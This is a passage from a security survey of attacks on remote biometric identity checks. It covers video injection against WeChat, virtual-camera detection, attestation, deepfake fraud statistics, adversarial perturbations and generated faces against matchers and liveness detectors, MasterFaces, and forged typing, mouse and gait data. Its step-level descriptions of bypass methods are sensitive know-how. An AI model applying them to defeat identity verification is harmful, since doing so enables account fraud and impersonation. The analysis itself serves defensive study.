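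Repairing such a protocol can take several attempts, as the researchers found with WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. WeChat's phone software made a demanding liveness check, but its server didn't, and an AB attack succeeded. WeChat then began uploading a video as well and checked that it showed the same face as the pictures. Since the server didn't check whether the video was live, the researchers got past it with a video made from one photo. Next, WeChat had the server check how the face reflected a random sequence of colours from the screen. The researchers found a way to make the sequence predictable and prepared pictures to match. A third repair protected the randomness and added other risk checks. The researchers then judged the attacks very hard to carry out, though they thought altered camera hardware and a well-made video could still work in theory.

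The vendors had fixed all the named apps by the time the paper appeared, so its results describe the apps of 2021. Most strengthened their existing checks, filtered out suspicious requests and required a second proof of identity, such as a text-message code, for sensitive operations.

### Testing whether a camera behaves like hardware

A service can also try to detect the substitution directly. The camera's name is unreliable evidence because attackers can change it. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,812 sessions with virtual cameras and couldn't identify the software from the camera's name in 2,078 of them. Many names were missing or had been replaced with something innocuous, such as "front" or "back".

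The researchers, from the verification company Verigram, tested the camera's behaviour instead. During a browser session, their web page requests several changes to the camera's picture height, including unusual values such as 11 or 1,001 pixels, and then different frame rates, from 1 to 200 a second. For each request, the page records the requested value, the value the browser reported, the value that took effect, and how long the change took. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, whereas a virtual camera makes the change in software, often much faster, and sometimes reports a change that never happened.

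In one pair of sessions on the same type of computer and browser, the physical camera took more than fifty times as long as OBS Studio, a popular virtual camera program, to switch to heights of 240, 640 and 1,001 pixels. OBS Studio's maximum resolution was also only 640 × 360, compared with 1920 × 1080 for the physical camera. The differences are rarely so clear, and cameras, browsers and operating systems vary so much that no single measurement separates real cameras from virtual ones, so the researchers trained a model to combine the measurements.

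They had 30,000 genuine sessions in addition to the attacks, and used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The AUC was above 0.9, which sounds good until one sets a threshold:

| Virtual cameras missed (APCER) | Genuine sessions rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The last row means little because the test set contained only about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of those is about half a session. The first row is more useful. If attacks made up 1% of sessions, that setting would reject about 16 genuine customers for every attack it caught. A bank could not turn customers away on that basis, but it could use the result to decide who gets an additional check. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues likewise recommend a lenient setting alongside other defences. They also report that training on a larger dataset gave noticeably better results.

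Response times depend partly on the browser and operating system, so the model may have learned to recognise attackers' usual computers as well as their cameras. Linux computers supplied 225 attacks but only nine genuine sessions, while most genuine sessions came from Chrome on Android. The researchers didn't report a separate test on virtual cameras absent from the training data.

Someone who controls the device could slow a virtual camera down to imitate hardware, or change the measurements before the page sends them. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effort would probably outweigh the benefit. That may be true for a lone fraudster, but a developer who sells injection tools needs to solve the problem only once to sell the solution to many buyers. A USB capture device may also evade the test, because it is real hardware. The test doesn't cover attacks that replace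 the video after it leaves the camera.

### Attestation of the app and the device

A mobile app can obtain stronger evidence than a web page can. In attestation, the phone signs a statement about its own condition. The server sends the phone a random number. The phone checks whether it started up with approved software and whether the app is the published version, then signs the findings together with the number. In the strongest form, the signing key stays inside a protected chip. The server verifies the signature and the number, so an attacker cannot reuse an old statement from an uncompromised phone.

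If the server requires such a statement, emulators and altered apps become much harder to use, but the protection depends on how much of the process runs in secure hardware. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers manipulated or bypassed Google's SafetyNet and Play Integrity services, and attribute this to checks that ran in a part of the phone the user could control. In their own tests, a carefully modified version of Android got past every app's environment checks. They tested whatever checks each app had in 2021, so the results don't show how well an attacker would do against a server that accepts only statements signed in hardware.

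Ordinary fraudsters may have less success than these researchers. In the tests for the World Economic Forum, injection tools sometimes got past browser checks, but they generally failed against apps with built-in integrity checks and live prompts. Four of the eight tools needed deep control of the phone's operating system, which an app can often detect. Most also couldn't reliably keep the video in time with the prompts. The testers didn't try the tools against every commercial product, and they warn that their small sample may not represent the best tools available.

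An attacker can also modify the camera hardware or hold a screen in front of the lens. Neither changes the software, so the phone can still correctly report that its app and operating system are intact. Motion readings from the phone can help show whether it filmed the scene, but an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to forge those too.

Attestation also fails for some honest customers, whose old or modified phones can't provide a valid statement. If the bank sends them to a browser check instead, attackers can choose the same route and avoid attestation, which then screens only honest customers.

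### Signing the picture at capture

Attestation covers the software around the camera, while signed capture covers the frames themselves. The camera sends its frames straight to an isolated part of the processor, which signs them together with a fresh number from the server before any ordinary app can access them. If someone later changes or replaces a frame, the signature no longer matches. This would stop virtual cameras, altered apps and altered traffic, as long as the signing key remained secret and the server rejected unsigned video.

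Zhang and colleagues ranked hardware-protected cameras as the strongest of the camera defences they considered, but didn't measure how well these cameras resist attack. Few phones supported them at the time. Most of the apps they tested took frames through the ordinary camera functions, which are the easiest to intercept.

A signature shows which camera produced a picture, but not what was in front of the lens. An attacker could still connect false hardware ahead of the point where the picture is signed, though this requires physical work on each phone. He could also film a screen, but that would bring back the glare and moiré patterns that the presentation-attack detector could detect.

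Victor Mendez of the company Verifyo would rather stop relying on the camera, Biometric Update reports. A trusted issuer would sign facts about the customer, and the bank would check that signature instead of a face. This would make deepfakes irrelevant to the bank's decision, but the issuer would still have to identify the customer before signing, and the bank would have to confirm that the person presenting the credential owns it. Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar for returning customers. The phone recognises the owner's face locally, then confirms the login with a private key. The key has to be registered first, so this can't replace identity checks when someone opens an account.

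CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, deals with how laboratories test defences against injection.

### How often attackers inject video

No public count covers the whole market. Each vendor counts only the attempts it recognised among its own clients, so the figures omit successful attacks that nobody noticed.

Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) gives a widely reported count of deepfake fraud. The cybersecurity company helped one financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to pass its identity check for loans with deepfake photos, and 5,702 fraudulent accounts. Group-IB doesn't separate attempts that injected pictures from those that showed them to a camera, so the 8,065 attempts may not all be injections.

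The dates are also inconsistent. Group-IB gives the period as January to August 2025 but places 1,618 of the attempts between September and December 2024, so the total of 8,065 seems to cover twelve months. Group-IB also mentions 88 devices, which is the number of new devices on its chart for January to August 2025. The chart shows another 130 for the previous four months, so dividing 8,065 by 88 would probably overstate how often fraudsters used each device.

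Group-IB credits detection rules introduced at the end of November 2024 with cutting the number of new devices from 64 that month to two in December. But attempts rose from about 400 a month in late 2024 to about 800 a month in 2025, if Group-IB's dates for them are right. Fraudsters may have reused devices that Group-IB had already counted, so the fall in new devices doesn't show that fraud declined.

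Persona's figures are much larger and suggest that injection is still the less common method. It recorded more than 27 million fraudulent selfie attempts, of which 86.2% were presentation attacks and 10.3%, or 2.8 million, were injections, according to Biometric Update's *Persona sees fraud slop pale next to simple presentation attacks* (2026). Basic virtual cameras accounted for over 80% of the injections. But Persona identifies injections partly with models that detect virtual cameras and emulators, according to its *26H1 selfie fraud report* (2026). Better-hidden attacks are more likely to escape those models, so the true share of injections could be higher and the share that used basic tools lower. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since some groups use bots to make hundreds of thousands of attempts.

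Mendez cites a very different figure for 2022, when injection attacks were supposedly about five times as common as presentation attacks. The two sources may cover different kinds of service and count attacks differently, so the difference doesn't show that injection has become rarer. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) points to rapid growth on Apple devices in the second half of 2025. A 1,151% rise means about 12.5 times as many attacks, which could be an increase from 10 to 125 or from 10,000 to 125,000.

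## Small perturbations and generated faces that mislead the models

An attacker who can inject video can also alter the pixels of each frame before sending it, turning it into an adversarial example. The altered frame may still look to a person like the attacker, or like a deepfake that the detector would normally catch.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) distinguishes impersonation attacks, in which the attacker wants the system to accept them as another legitimate user, from obfuscation attacks, in which the attacker only wants to avoid being recognised. Impersonation is harder because the altered picture has to match one chosen person.

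### How tiny changes add up

Let x be the attacker's picture, v the victim's photo and f the part of the matcher that turns a picture into an embedding. The attacker looks for a change d that will

maximise cos(f(x + d), f(v)), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Here dᵢ is the change to one colour value in one pixel, and e is the budget, the most that any value may change. Researchers often set e to about 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this allows a change of up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

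A simple linear model shows why that can be enough. Suppose the similarity were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and darkens each of the others by 0.03. Every change adds 0.03 × 0.001, or 0.00003, to the similarity. Together they add 0.3, so a stranger who scored 0.4 now scores 0.7 and passes a threshold of 0.6. The largest possible gain is

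e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights. More pixels allow a larger gain, even though no single pixel changes by more than e. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.003, because most of its effects cancel out. A matcher can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still fail on a pattern that is no easier to see.

In a real matcher, the effect of each pixel depends on the rest of the picture, so the attacker moves in small steps and recalculates after each one. The gradient g gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the similarity. The projected-gradient step is

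d ← clip(d + a × sign(g), −e, e)

where a is the step size, sign(g) keeps only the direction, and clip cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five deepfake detectors with a step size of 4/255 and a budget of 9/255. Three steps that all brightened the same pixel would add 12 levels, which clip would reduce to 9. When the attacker had full access to the detector, four such steps succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a method that takes only one step.

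### Deceiving the matcher and the detector together

The same procedure works against a deepfake or liveness detector if the attacker lowers the detector's suspicion score instead of raising the similarity score. An attacker with a good face swap may need only this, since swaps usually match the victim already. An attacker who starts from another face has to pass both face verification and liveness detection, the two functions in the decision that Amada and colleagues describe. Changes that help pass one can make it harder to pass the other.

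Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, tested attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures from a standard liveness dataset. In each pair, the attacker's picture was a spoof, such as a photographed print or screen, and the victim's was live. Attacks aimed only at the matcher fooled it up to 84% of the time, but they fooled both the matcher and the liveness detector at most 3.6% of the time.

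The researchers then attacked both models at once. Simply adding the two goals together fooled both in 41% of cases when the attacker had the liveness detector, and in 9% when the detector was unfamiliar. The main difficulty was that the two gradients often pushed the same pixel in opposite directions. A method that reduced these conflicts, and also made the spoof's visual style closer to a live picture's, raised the figures to 56% and 37% in the same experiment. When the attack started from other matchers, success against the unfamiliar detector was as low as 15%.

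These attackers had an unusually hard task because they started with spoofed pictures. Someone who injects a clean, live picture of himself starts with one the liveness detector should accept, and only has to keep his changes from causing a rejection. The 3.6% figure therefore probably understates the threat from matcher-only attacks when the attacker can inject video.

### Attacks built on a substitute model

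Banks don't publish their models, so an attacker usually builds the adversarial example on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hopes it also fools the bank's model. This transfer is possible because models trained for the same task often have similar weaknesses.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors to find out when fakes altered to fool one detector also fool others. The detectors combined six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. The researchers used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fake images to fool each detector, then tested the altered images on the other 59. Over 99% of the fakes passed as real on the detector they were built for. On the other detectors, an average of 7.2% passed when altered with AutoAttack and 19.5% when altered with a version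 of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The attacks succeeded more often when the two detectors had more in common. Sharing a network design raised AutoAttack's success rate by 22 percentage points. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. Many developers start from the same public pretrained networks, so an attacker may be able to choose a good surrogate without inside knowledge.

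The averages describe an attacker who picks one surrogate blindly. Mamede and colleagues also found that 64.5% of fakes had at least one altered version that passed, even after they excluded surrogates with the target's network design or its complete set of training fakes. But that still left 60 to 80 versions of every picture, and the attacker would have to try them on the target to learn which one worked. The attacker would succeed much less often against a service that allows only a few attempts. However, a low average from poorly chosen surrogates doesn't show that a detector is robust. The detectors were also fairly weak before any attack, with a mean AUC of 0.753 on a mixture of fakes, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

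Serrano and colleagues found much higher transfer rates. Their projected-gradient attack succeeded 89.8% of the time against detectors with a different design, and 66.7% of the time when the pictures also came from a different dataset. All five of their detectors, including the surrogates, were trained on the same collection of fakes. Given the effect of shared training data in the larger study, these rates probably apply to an attacker who knows roughly what data the bank's detector was trained on.

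### Learning from scores

An attacker who can submit pictures and see their scores doesn't need access to the model's gradient, because they can estimate it from the scores. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) did this by adding a random pattern to one copy of a fake picture, subtracting it from another, and comparing the two scores. The copy that the detector rates as more genuine shows which direction to change the picture. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate good enough for the usual gradient steps.

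*Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, 2024) compared gradient, query and transfer attacks on liveness detectors, using published research models. Its query attack was a simpler kind that tries small changes and keeps those that improve the score. The table gives the share of spoofs that passed as live.

| Attack | CDCN | SAFAS |
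|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| Gradient, 1 step | 14.5% | 93.1% |
| Gradient, 10 steps | 40.8% | 100% |
| Scores, 1 query | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| Scores, 1,000 queries | 62.3% | 22.9% |
| Transfer from the other model | 72.4% | 16.5% |

SAFAS failed almost completely against an attacker with its gradient but held up well against score queries, while CDCN did better against the gradient and worse against the queries. A developer who had tested either model with only one kind of attack could have badly misjudged it. The transfer attack on CDCN also did better than the ten-step gradient attack, although its makers had no access to CDCN. Ten steps were evidently too few to find the worst case, unless the transferred changes were simply larger. (The paper's table labels the two transfer results the other way round, but its text and the accompanying BPCER figures support the order given here.)

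Most banks tell a customer only whether the check succeeded and limit the number of attempts, so it is impractical for an attacker to collect scores from the bank's own system. Xu and colleagues therefore rate adversarial attacks as less likely than deepfakes or presentation attacks. These restrictions protect less well if the bank uses a matching service that anyone can buy, because the attacker can pay for an account and collect scores there.

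### What video adds

A ten-second selfie video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames. At 1,000 queries a frame, an attacker would need 300,000 queries to alter them all. Even with a surrogate model on the attacker's own computer, a live face swap leaves only about 33 milliseconds to create and alter each frame. Compression and resizing can then remove the changes before the frame reaches the target model.

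In 2020, Carlini and Farid showed that attackers could evade deepfake detectors by changing either the pixels of a fake or the internal inputs from which a generator produces it, according to Mamede and colleagues. The same year, Hussain and colleagues extended the pixel attack to video by cutting the face out of each frame, altering it and putting it back. With full access to the detector, the attack succeeded 99.05% of the time on uncompressed frames, but the changes did not survive video compression.

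Hussain and colleagues looked for a change that would work after most distortions by optimising over many distorted copies of each frame. At every step, the software blurred, shifted and resized the frame or added noise, then averaged the results. The team reports that the resulting fakes survived image and video compression. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the 60-detector study used the same technique and transferred better than AutoAttack, but the two attacks differed in other ways too, so the averaging may not be the reason.

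An attacker can avoid calculating a new change for every frame by using a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many pictures. In 2021, Neekhara and colleagues reused one pattern across frames and videos, and it also worked against detectors they hadn't used to make it. They tested only four detection systems, all built from leading entries to the same competition.

Some newer detectors examine how a face changes over time, and attackers can alter those changes too. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested nine such detectors in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*. They divided the face into patches and measured how each patch's brightness changed over 16 frames. They then used a Fourier transform to separate these changes into slow and fast frequencies, suppressed one frequency at a time, and rebuilt the video, leaving the timing of the others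 unchanged.

This fixed filter needs no gradients or queries, yet it cut the detectors' AUC by up to 41.2%. That would take a detector from 0.95 to 0.56, close to chance. The detectors had apparently learned to rely on the strength of particular rhythms, which ordinary filtering or re-encoding can also change. The 41.2% is the largest drop among the detectors and rhythms tested, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which rhythm to suppress.

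### Patterns worn on the face

An attacker can also wear an adversarial pattern in front of a real camera. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey, symmetrical forehead patch. A program built the patch from soft blobs, using one matcher's similarity scores to choose each addition. After about 10,000 queries, the patch worked in digital and physical tests, and it also fooled a different matcher. It only stops a matcher from recognising the wearer, so it could help someone hide from a watchlist but wouldn't help him match the photo in a stolen passport.

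Other researchers disguise the changes as make-up. Much of this work uses image-editing models to add the make-up to a digital picture, so its success rates don't measure how well cosmetics on a real face would work. A physical attack also has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle, and a bank may notice or reject a large patch on a customer's forehead.

### A generated face that matches someone else

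Instead of altering a photo, an attacker can generate a new face that the matcher confuses with the victim's. *Adv-TGD* (2026) does this by adjusting a diffusion model's internal inputs using gradients from three surrogate matchers, then tests the face on a matcher that is not among the three. In its tests, unaltered pictures passed as the target in 4.3% of cases on average, and in 13.6% for one combination of matcher and dataset. Success rates for generated faces need to be compared with such a baseline.

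*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs neither gradients nor a long series of queries. It exploits the fact that matchers tend to place embeddings of people who share an attribute, such as gender or skin colour, in the same region. If that region spans k of the embedding's d dimensions, the expected squared similarity between a random target and the nearest point in the region is k/d. With 100 of 512 dimensions, the typical similarity is about √(100/512), or 0.44, which is above the 0.34 that the paper gives as a common threshold for a match. For many photos of men, there should therefore be a woman's face that the matcher accepts as the same person.

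To find that face, the attacker prepares 100 reference faces with the chosen attribute and asks the matching service to score the target's photo against each one. The attacker then calculates

new embedding ∝ Aᵀ R⁻¹ s

where s is the list of 100 scores, A contains the reference faces' embeddings from the attacker's own matcher, and R records how similar the reference faces are to one another. R is needed because a target who resembles one reference face will also score well against others like it, and a simple sum would count that resemblance several times. A separate model turns the new embedding into a picture.

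None of the 100 queries depends on the answer to an earlier one, so the attacker can send them all together. Defences that look for a series of gradually improving pictures would find nothing. The count excludes the scores needed for R, which covers every pair of reference faces, but the attacker has to collect those only once.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on CompareFaces, Amazon's commercial matching service. At the default threshold of 0.8, up to 93.9% of the generated faces matched their target and had the chosen gender. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest rate in that test was 13.7%. In a separate comparison on celebrity photos, which used race as well as gender, the success rate at 0.99 ranged from 8.6% to 41%. The method succeeded far less often without queries to Amazon, with 22% to 63% of the celebrity faces matching at the default threshold.

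The researchers also tried the attack on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They generated faces from their own selfies and uploaded them as profile pictures. Then they completed the apps' live checks with their real faces and received verification badges, even though the profile picture could appear to show someone of a different gender. The attack was only partly effective on Tinder, which hasn't confirmed whose matcher it uses.

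This is a serious weakness for dating apps, because a fraudster could get a badge for an invented person. It doesn't show that the method can impersonate a stranger at a bank. The researchers passed the live checks as themselves, and the generated face only had to serve as the reference picture. At a bank, the reference is the victim's document portrait, so the attacker would have to supply live video in which the generated face moves, follows prompts and passes liveness detection. An attacker with the victim's photo could also make an ordinary face swap, which would match the portrait and look like the victim.

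Kim and colleagues suggest that services return only a decision, or add noise to their scores. A higher threshold t would also help, since the attack on a d-dimensional matcher needs at least d × t² reference faces. With 512 dimensions, raising t from 0.34 to 0.5 increases that minimum from about 60 to 128. Raising the threshold of an existing matcher would reject many genuine customers, but a prototype trained from the start for a higher threshold cut the attack's success by more than 80%.

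### Faces that match many people

The attacks described so far require a photo of the victim. A MasterFace is a face made to match as many people as possible, so that an attacker can try it on an account without knowing what the owner looks like. Early MasterFaces worked only on outdated matchers. Later studies found that on modern matchers they did no better than ordinary strangers' faces.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea using commercial services. The attacker gets 5, 10 or 30 attempts and learns only whether each was accepted, but can buy the same matching service that the target uses. The attacker first collects the service's similarity scores for pairs of public photos. A standard matrix calculation converts these scores into embeddings that match the service's own except for an unknown rotation. Rotation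 doesn't change the distances between embeddings, so the attacker can still see where faces cluster.

Using photos of 93,431 people, the researchers next chose a few points that lay within matching distance of as many faces as possible, then generated a face for each point. Collecting the scores from Amazon cost about $100. The table shows how often at least one attempt matched a face in a standard dataset, compared with trying random strangers' faces. The false match rate is the chance that the matcher accepts a single pair of different people.

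| False match rate | Attempts | Random strangers | MasterFaces | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.493% | 1.365% | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.920% | 5.218% | 1.8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.8 times |

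Across two datasets, the success rate increased 1.75- to 6.6-fold against Amazon's matcher and 2.9- to 9.5-fold against one of the open matchers. The largest increases came at the strictest setting, where matches are so rare that the ratios are unreliable. In the second dataset, for example, the 1.75-fold increase is based on a success rate of 0.014% among 10,572 people, or between one and two matches.

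The absolute risk to any one account is small. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and five attempts, the MasterFaces in the table would match about 1 account in 700 (0.143%). They are more useful to an attacker who can try many accounts, or who faces a system that compares each visitor with everyone enrolled. If the 0.143% rate applied independently to each of 1,000 people enrolled at an office entrance, five MasterFaces would match at least one of them 76% of the time, compared with 39% for five random faces. A system of that size would normally use a stricter threshold for this reason.

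Paik and colleagues submitted digital pictures directly to the matchers and did not attack a deployed service. A real attacker would also have to get each MasterFace past liveness detection. The method is of little use to an attacker opening a bank account with a stolen document, because the document already shows the face they need to match.

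## Forged typing, mouse movement, touch and gait

A system that verifies people by their mouse movements receives only a list of times and coordinates, which a program can generate without anyone moving a mouse. Khan and colleagues recommend mouse dynamics partly because an impostor would struggle to move a mouse the way someone else does. That is plausible for a person using a real mouse, but it doesn't apply to a program that writes the data directly.

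Forgers have four main ways to produce the list.

| Method | What the forger needs | What reaches the verifier | What may betray it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitation | A chance to study the victim, and practice | Real movement by the wrong person | The forger's own habits |
| Replay | A recording of the victim | The victim's real timings | A near-exact match with an earlier session, or movements that don't suit the page |
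| Population statistics | Data on how people in general behave | Artificial timings within the human range | Missing links between one timing and the next |
| Generative model | Many samples from the victim or other people | Artificial timings with human-like patterns | Traces left by the generator |

### Imitation by hand and by software

The invented typist in the first section held the "t" of "to" for 95 milliseconds on average, paused for 70 and held the "o" for 85. With the threshold used there, an imitator could miss those times by 15, 30 and 15 milliseconds and still pass. That takes precise timing, but attackers can practise. Mayrhofer and colleagues list trained imitators among the known threats to phone authentication, citing research that includes work on gait. The imitator also has to find out the victim's rhythm. Wandji Piugie's *Performance and Security Evaluation of Behavioral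 Biometric Systems* cites a 2022 attack that extracted a typing pattern from a screen recording.

Software can reproduce the stored timings of 95, 70 and 85 milliseconds exactly, without practice. The forgery is then at distance 0 from the stored profile, while the genuine sample in the example was at 0.5. A check that measures only distance would therefore rate the forgery as a better match than the owner's own typing.

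*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) compares earlier attacks on keystroke identity checks. Their success rates range from 20–40% for a 2013 attack that used the victim's typing profile to just over 60% for a 2022 attack that used a generative model. These rates are only a rough guide because the experiments attacked different verifiers.

### Replaying a recording

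In 2011, Rahman, Balagani and Phoha described a "snoop-forge-replay" attack on continuous keystroke checks. The attacker records some of the victim's typing, forges new typing from it and plays the result to the verifier. The attacker has to forge typing because the recording rarely contains the text they want to enter. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) cites this attack as early evidence that even simple forgeries can substantially raise the false acceptance rate.

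Malware on the victim's computer can make the recording. This may be even easier on a phone, because Android lets apps read the motion sensors without asking the user (Yadav, Maurya and colleagues, *WhiteLie*, 2025).

A replay contains real human timings, so a model that has learned how people move has little reason to reject it. The verifier can instead compare the new session with old ones. *How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) tested this idea with dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two sequences are after stretching or compressing them in time. The distance between the first i values of sequence a and the first j values of sequence b is

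D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1)

Suppose a stored session has cursor speeds of 2, 5 and 1. A replay that holds the second speed for longer, giving 2, 5, 5 and 1, has a distance of 0 because the method matches both 5s to the stored 5. A new session by the owner, with speeds of 3, 4 and 2, has a distance of 3. People never repeat a movement exactly, so the check needs a lower limit on distance as well as an upper one.

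The study collected data on two websites and found that comparing new recordings with those the verifier had already received was essential for catching replays recorded on the same site. This comparison can't catch a recording the verifier has never received, such as one made on another site. The movements themselves were more useful against those replays, because a recording made during one task often doesn't fit another. A model trained on examples of both people and bots caught most of them, and a simple rule about where the clicks fell also worked. Models trained without labelled attacks did poorly. The model trained on both people and bots also caught every artificial movement in the test, but that result applies only to the generators used there.

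A forger can get past the lower limit by adding small random changes to a recording, but too much change would take it outside the owner's usual range. The defence therefore works best for people whose behaviour is consistent.

### Forging a stranger from averages

Population statistics let an attacker try an account without any sample of its owner's behaviour, and the attack works best on owners whose behaviour is close to average. If people in general type "to" with average times of 100, 90 and 90 milliseconds, those times differ from the invented owner's profile by 0.5, 1 and 0.5 of the usual deviations, or 0.67 on average. That is well under the threshold of 1.5, so a program that typed like the average person would pass. The same forgery would fail against a fast typist with averages of 70, 30 and 60 milliseconds and the same deviations, because its distance would be 3.

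Attackers can also use such statistics to control a machine. In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha used a robotic finger to make strokes on a phone's touchscreen, based on how people in general swipe. The touches were physical, so a check for injected touch events would not have detected them. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) reports that the attack raised the verifiers' equal error rates. Condrey gives it a success rate of about 50%, but lists it among attacks on typing, so that figure is doubtful.

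### Three attacks on mouse movement

*Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics* (Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues, 2019) compared several attack methods on the same verifiers. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but few studies allow such a direct comparison. The attacker used malware to record mouse movements on the victim's computer, but could not query the verifier or learn its decisions.

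The statistical attack counted how often the victim's cursor started in each place and made each size of step, then drew starting points and steps at random in those proportions. Using the victim's own statistics made it better informed than an attack based on population averages. In the imitation attack, a neural network learned from the recordings to predict the next cursor position from the previous ones. The surrogate attack trained a substitute verifier to separate the victim's movements from other people's, then gradually changed an arbitrary movement until the substitute accepted it, much as an attacker alters the pixels of a face.

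The researchers used data from 10 people in the Balabit dataset and 23 in the TWOS dataset. They attacked a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the owner's samples and everyone else's, and a neural network. The table shows the share of forged movements that each verifier accepted.

| | Balabit, SVM | Balabit, network | TWOS, SVM | TWOS, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EER before the attack | 23.1% | 12.5% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
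| Statistical | 61.5% | 31.8% | 39.0% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, four settings | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
| Surrogate of a different design | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
| Surrogate of the same design | 92.1% | 81.7% | 67.0% | 58.7% |

Against the SVM, the statistical attack did better than every imitation setting on the Balabit data, and better than the surrogates of a different design on TWOS. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the neural-network attacks consistently beat the statistical one. An attacker who doesn't know the verifier's design may therefore gain little from the extra work of a neural-network attack.

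The attacker did far better after guessing the verifier's design correctly. But part of the improvement may come from the attacker's data, which this version of the attack assumed was from the same group of people used to train the verifier, as might happen on a shared computer.

Tan and colleagues point out that a perfect copy of the owner's movements would pass only as often as the owner does. These verifiers raised alerts on 30% to 48% of genuine movements. The Balabit network accepted about 70% of genuine movements, and the best imitations passed 69% of the time.

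The surrogate attack can produce forgeries that the model accepts more often than the owner's real movements, because it searches for movements that the model accepts, whether or not they resemble the owner's. The Balabit SVM accepted 92% of the forgeries made with a surrogate of the same design, but 59% of the owner's movements.

### The acceptance region

FAR tests a model only at points where real people's behaviour falls, but a forger who can send data directly may choose any point. Zhao and colleagues call the set of all points that a model accepts its acceptance region:

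A = {x in [0, 1]ⁿ : the model accepts x}

Here x is a list of n features, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The volume of A is the probability that the model accepts a point chosen uniformly at random.

Suppose a model uses two features, each scaled from 0 to 1: how long a person holds a key and how long they pause before the next. All the owner's samples fall between 0.2 and 0.3 on both features, and everyone else's fall between 0.6 and 0.9. The model learns to accept any point whose two values add up to less than 1. Its FAR and FRR are both zero on these samples. But it accepts half of all possible points, so an attacker guessing at random has a 50% chance of being accepted on each attempt and would need two attempts on average.

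The owner's samples cover only 1% of the square, so most of the points the model accepts look nothing like the owner's typing, or anyone else's. For example, it accepts the point (0.05, 0.9), which combines a very short hold with a very long pause.

Adding features does not necessarily help. With ten features arranged in the same way, the owner's samples would cover one ten-billionth of the space, but a model with a boundary through the middle would still accept half of it. Training penalises a model only for misclassifying the samples it receives, so it does not penalise the model for accepting the empty space between and around them. The accepted region is usually larger if the owner's behaviour varies a lot and smaller if other people's behaviour does.

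Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on rebuilt versions of published gait, touch, face and voice systems by submitting a million random points for each user. The table gives the averages for gait and touch, with thresholds set as close as possible to the equal error rate.

| Model | Gait: FAR | Gait: random points accepted | Touch: FAR | Touch: random points accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 16% | 24% | 32.5% | 49% |
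| Radial SVM | 14% | 18% | 26.5% | 41% |
| Random forest | 9% | 3% | 21% | 23% |
| Neural network | 21.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 30% |

Random points were accepted more often than real impostors' samples in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and biometric. The largest gap was in a face system, which accepted 3% of other people's samples and 78% of random points. Averages also hide the users most at risk. Some of the gait models accepted nearly every random point, although their FAR was only around 20%. Raising the threshold made little difference for several of the models, because they scored points in the empty space as highly as the owner's samples.

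The gait data came from 30 people carrying a phone and also included activities such as sitting and climbing stairs. The touch data came from 35 people, and the models used one swipe per decision. Combining several swipes would normally lower the error rates, so the touch figures are for a weaker system than a bank would probably use.

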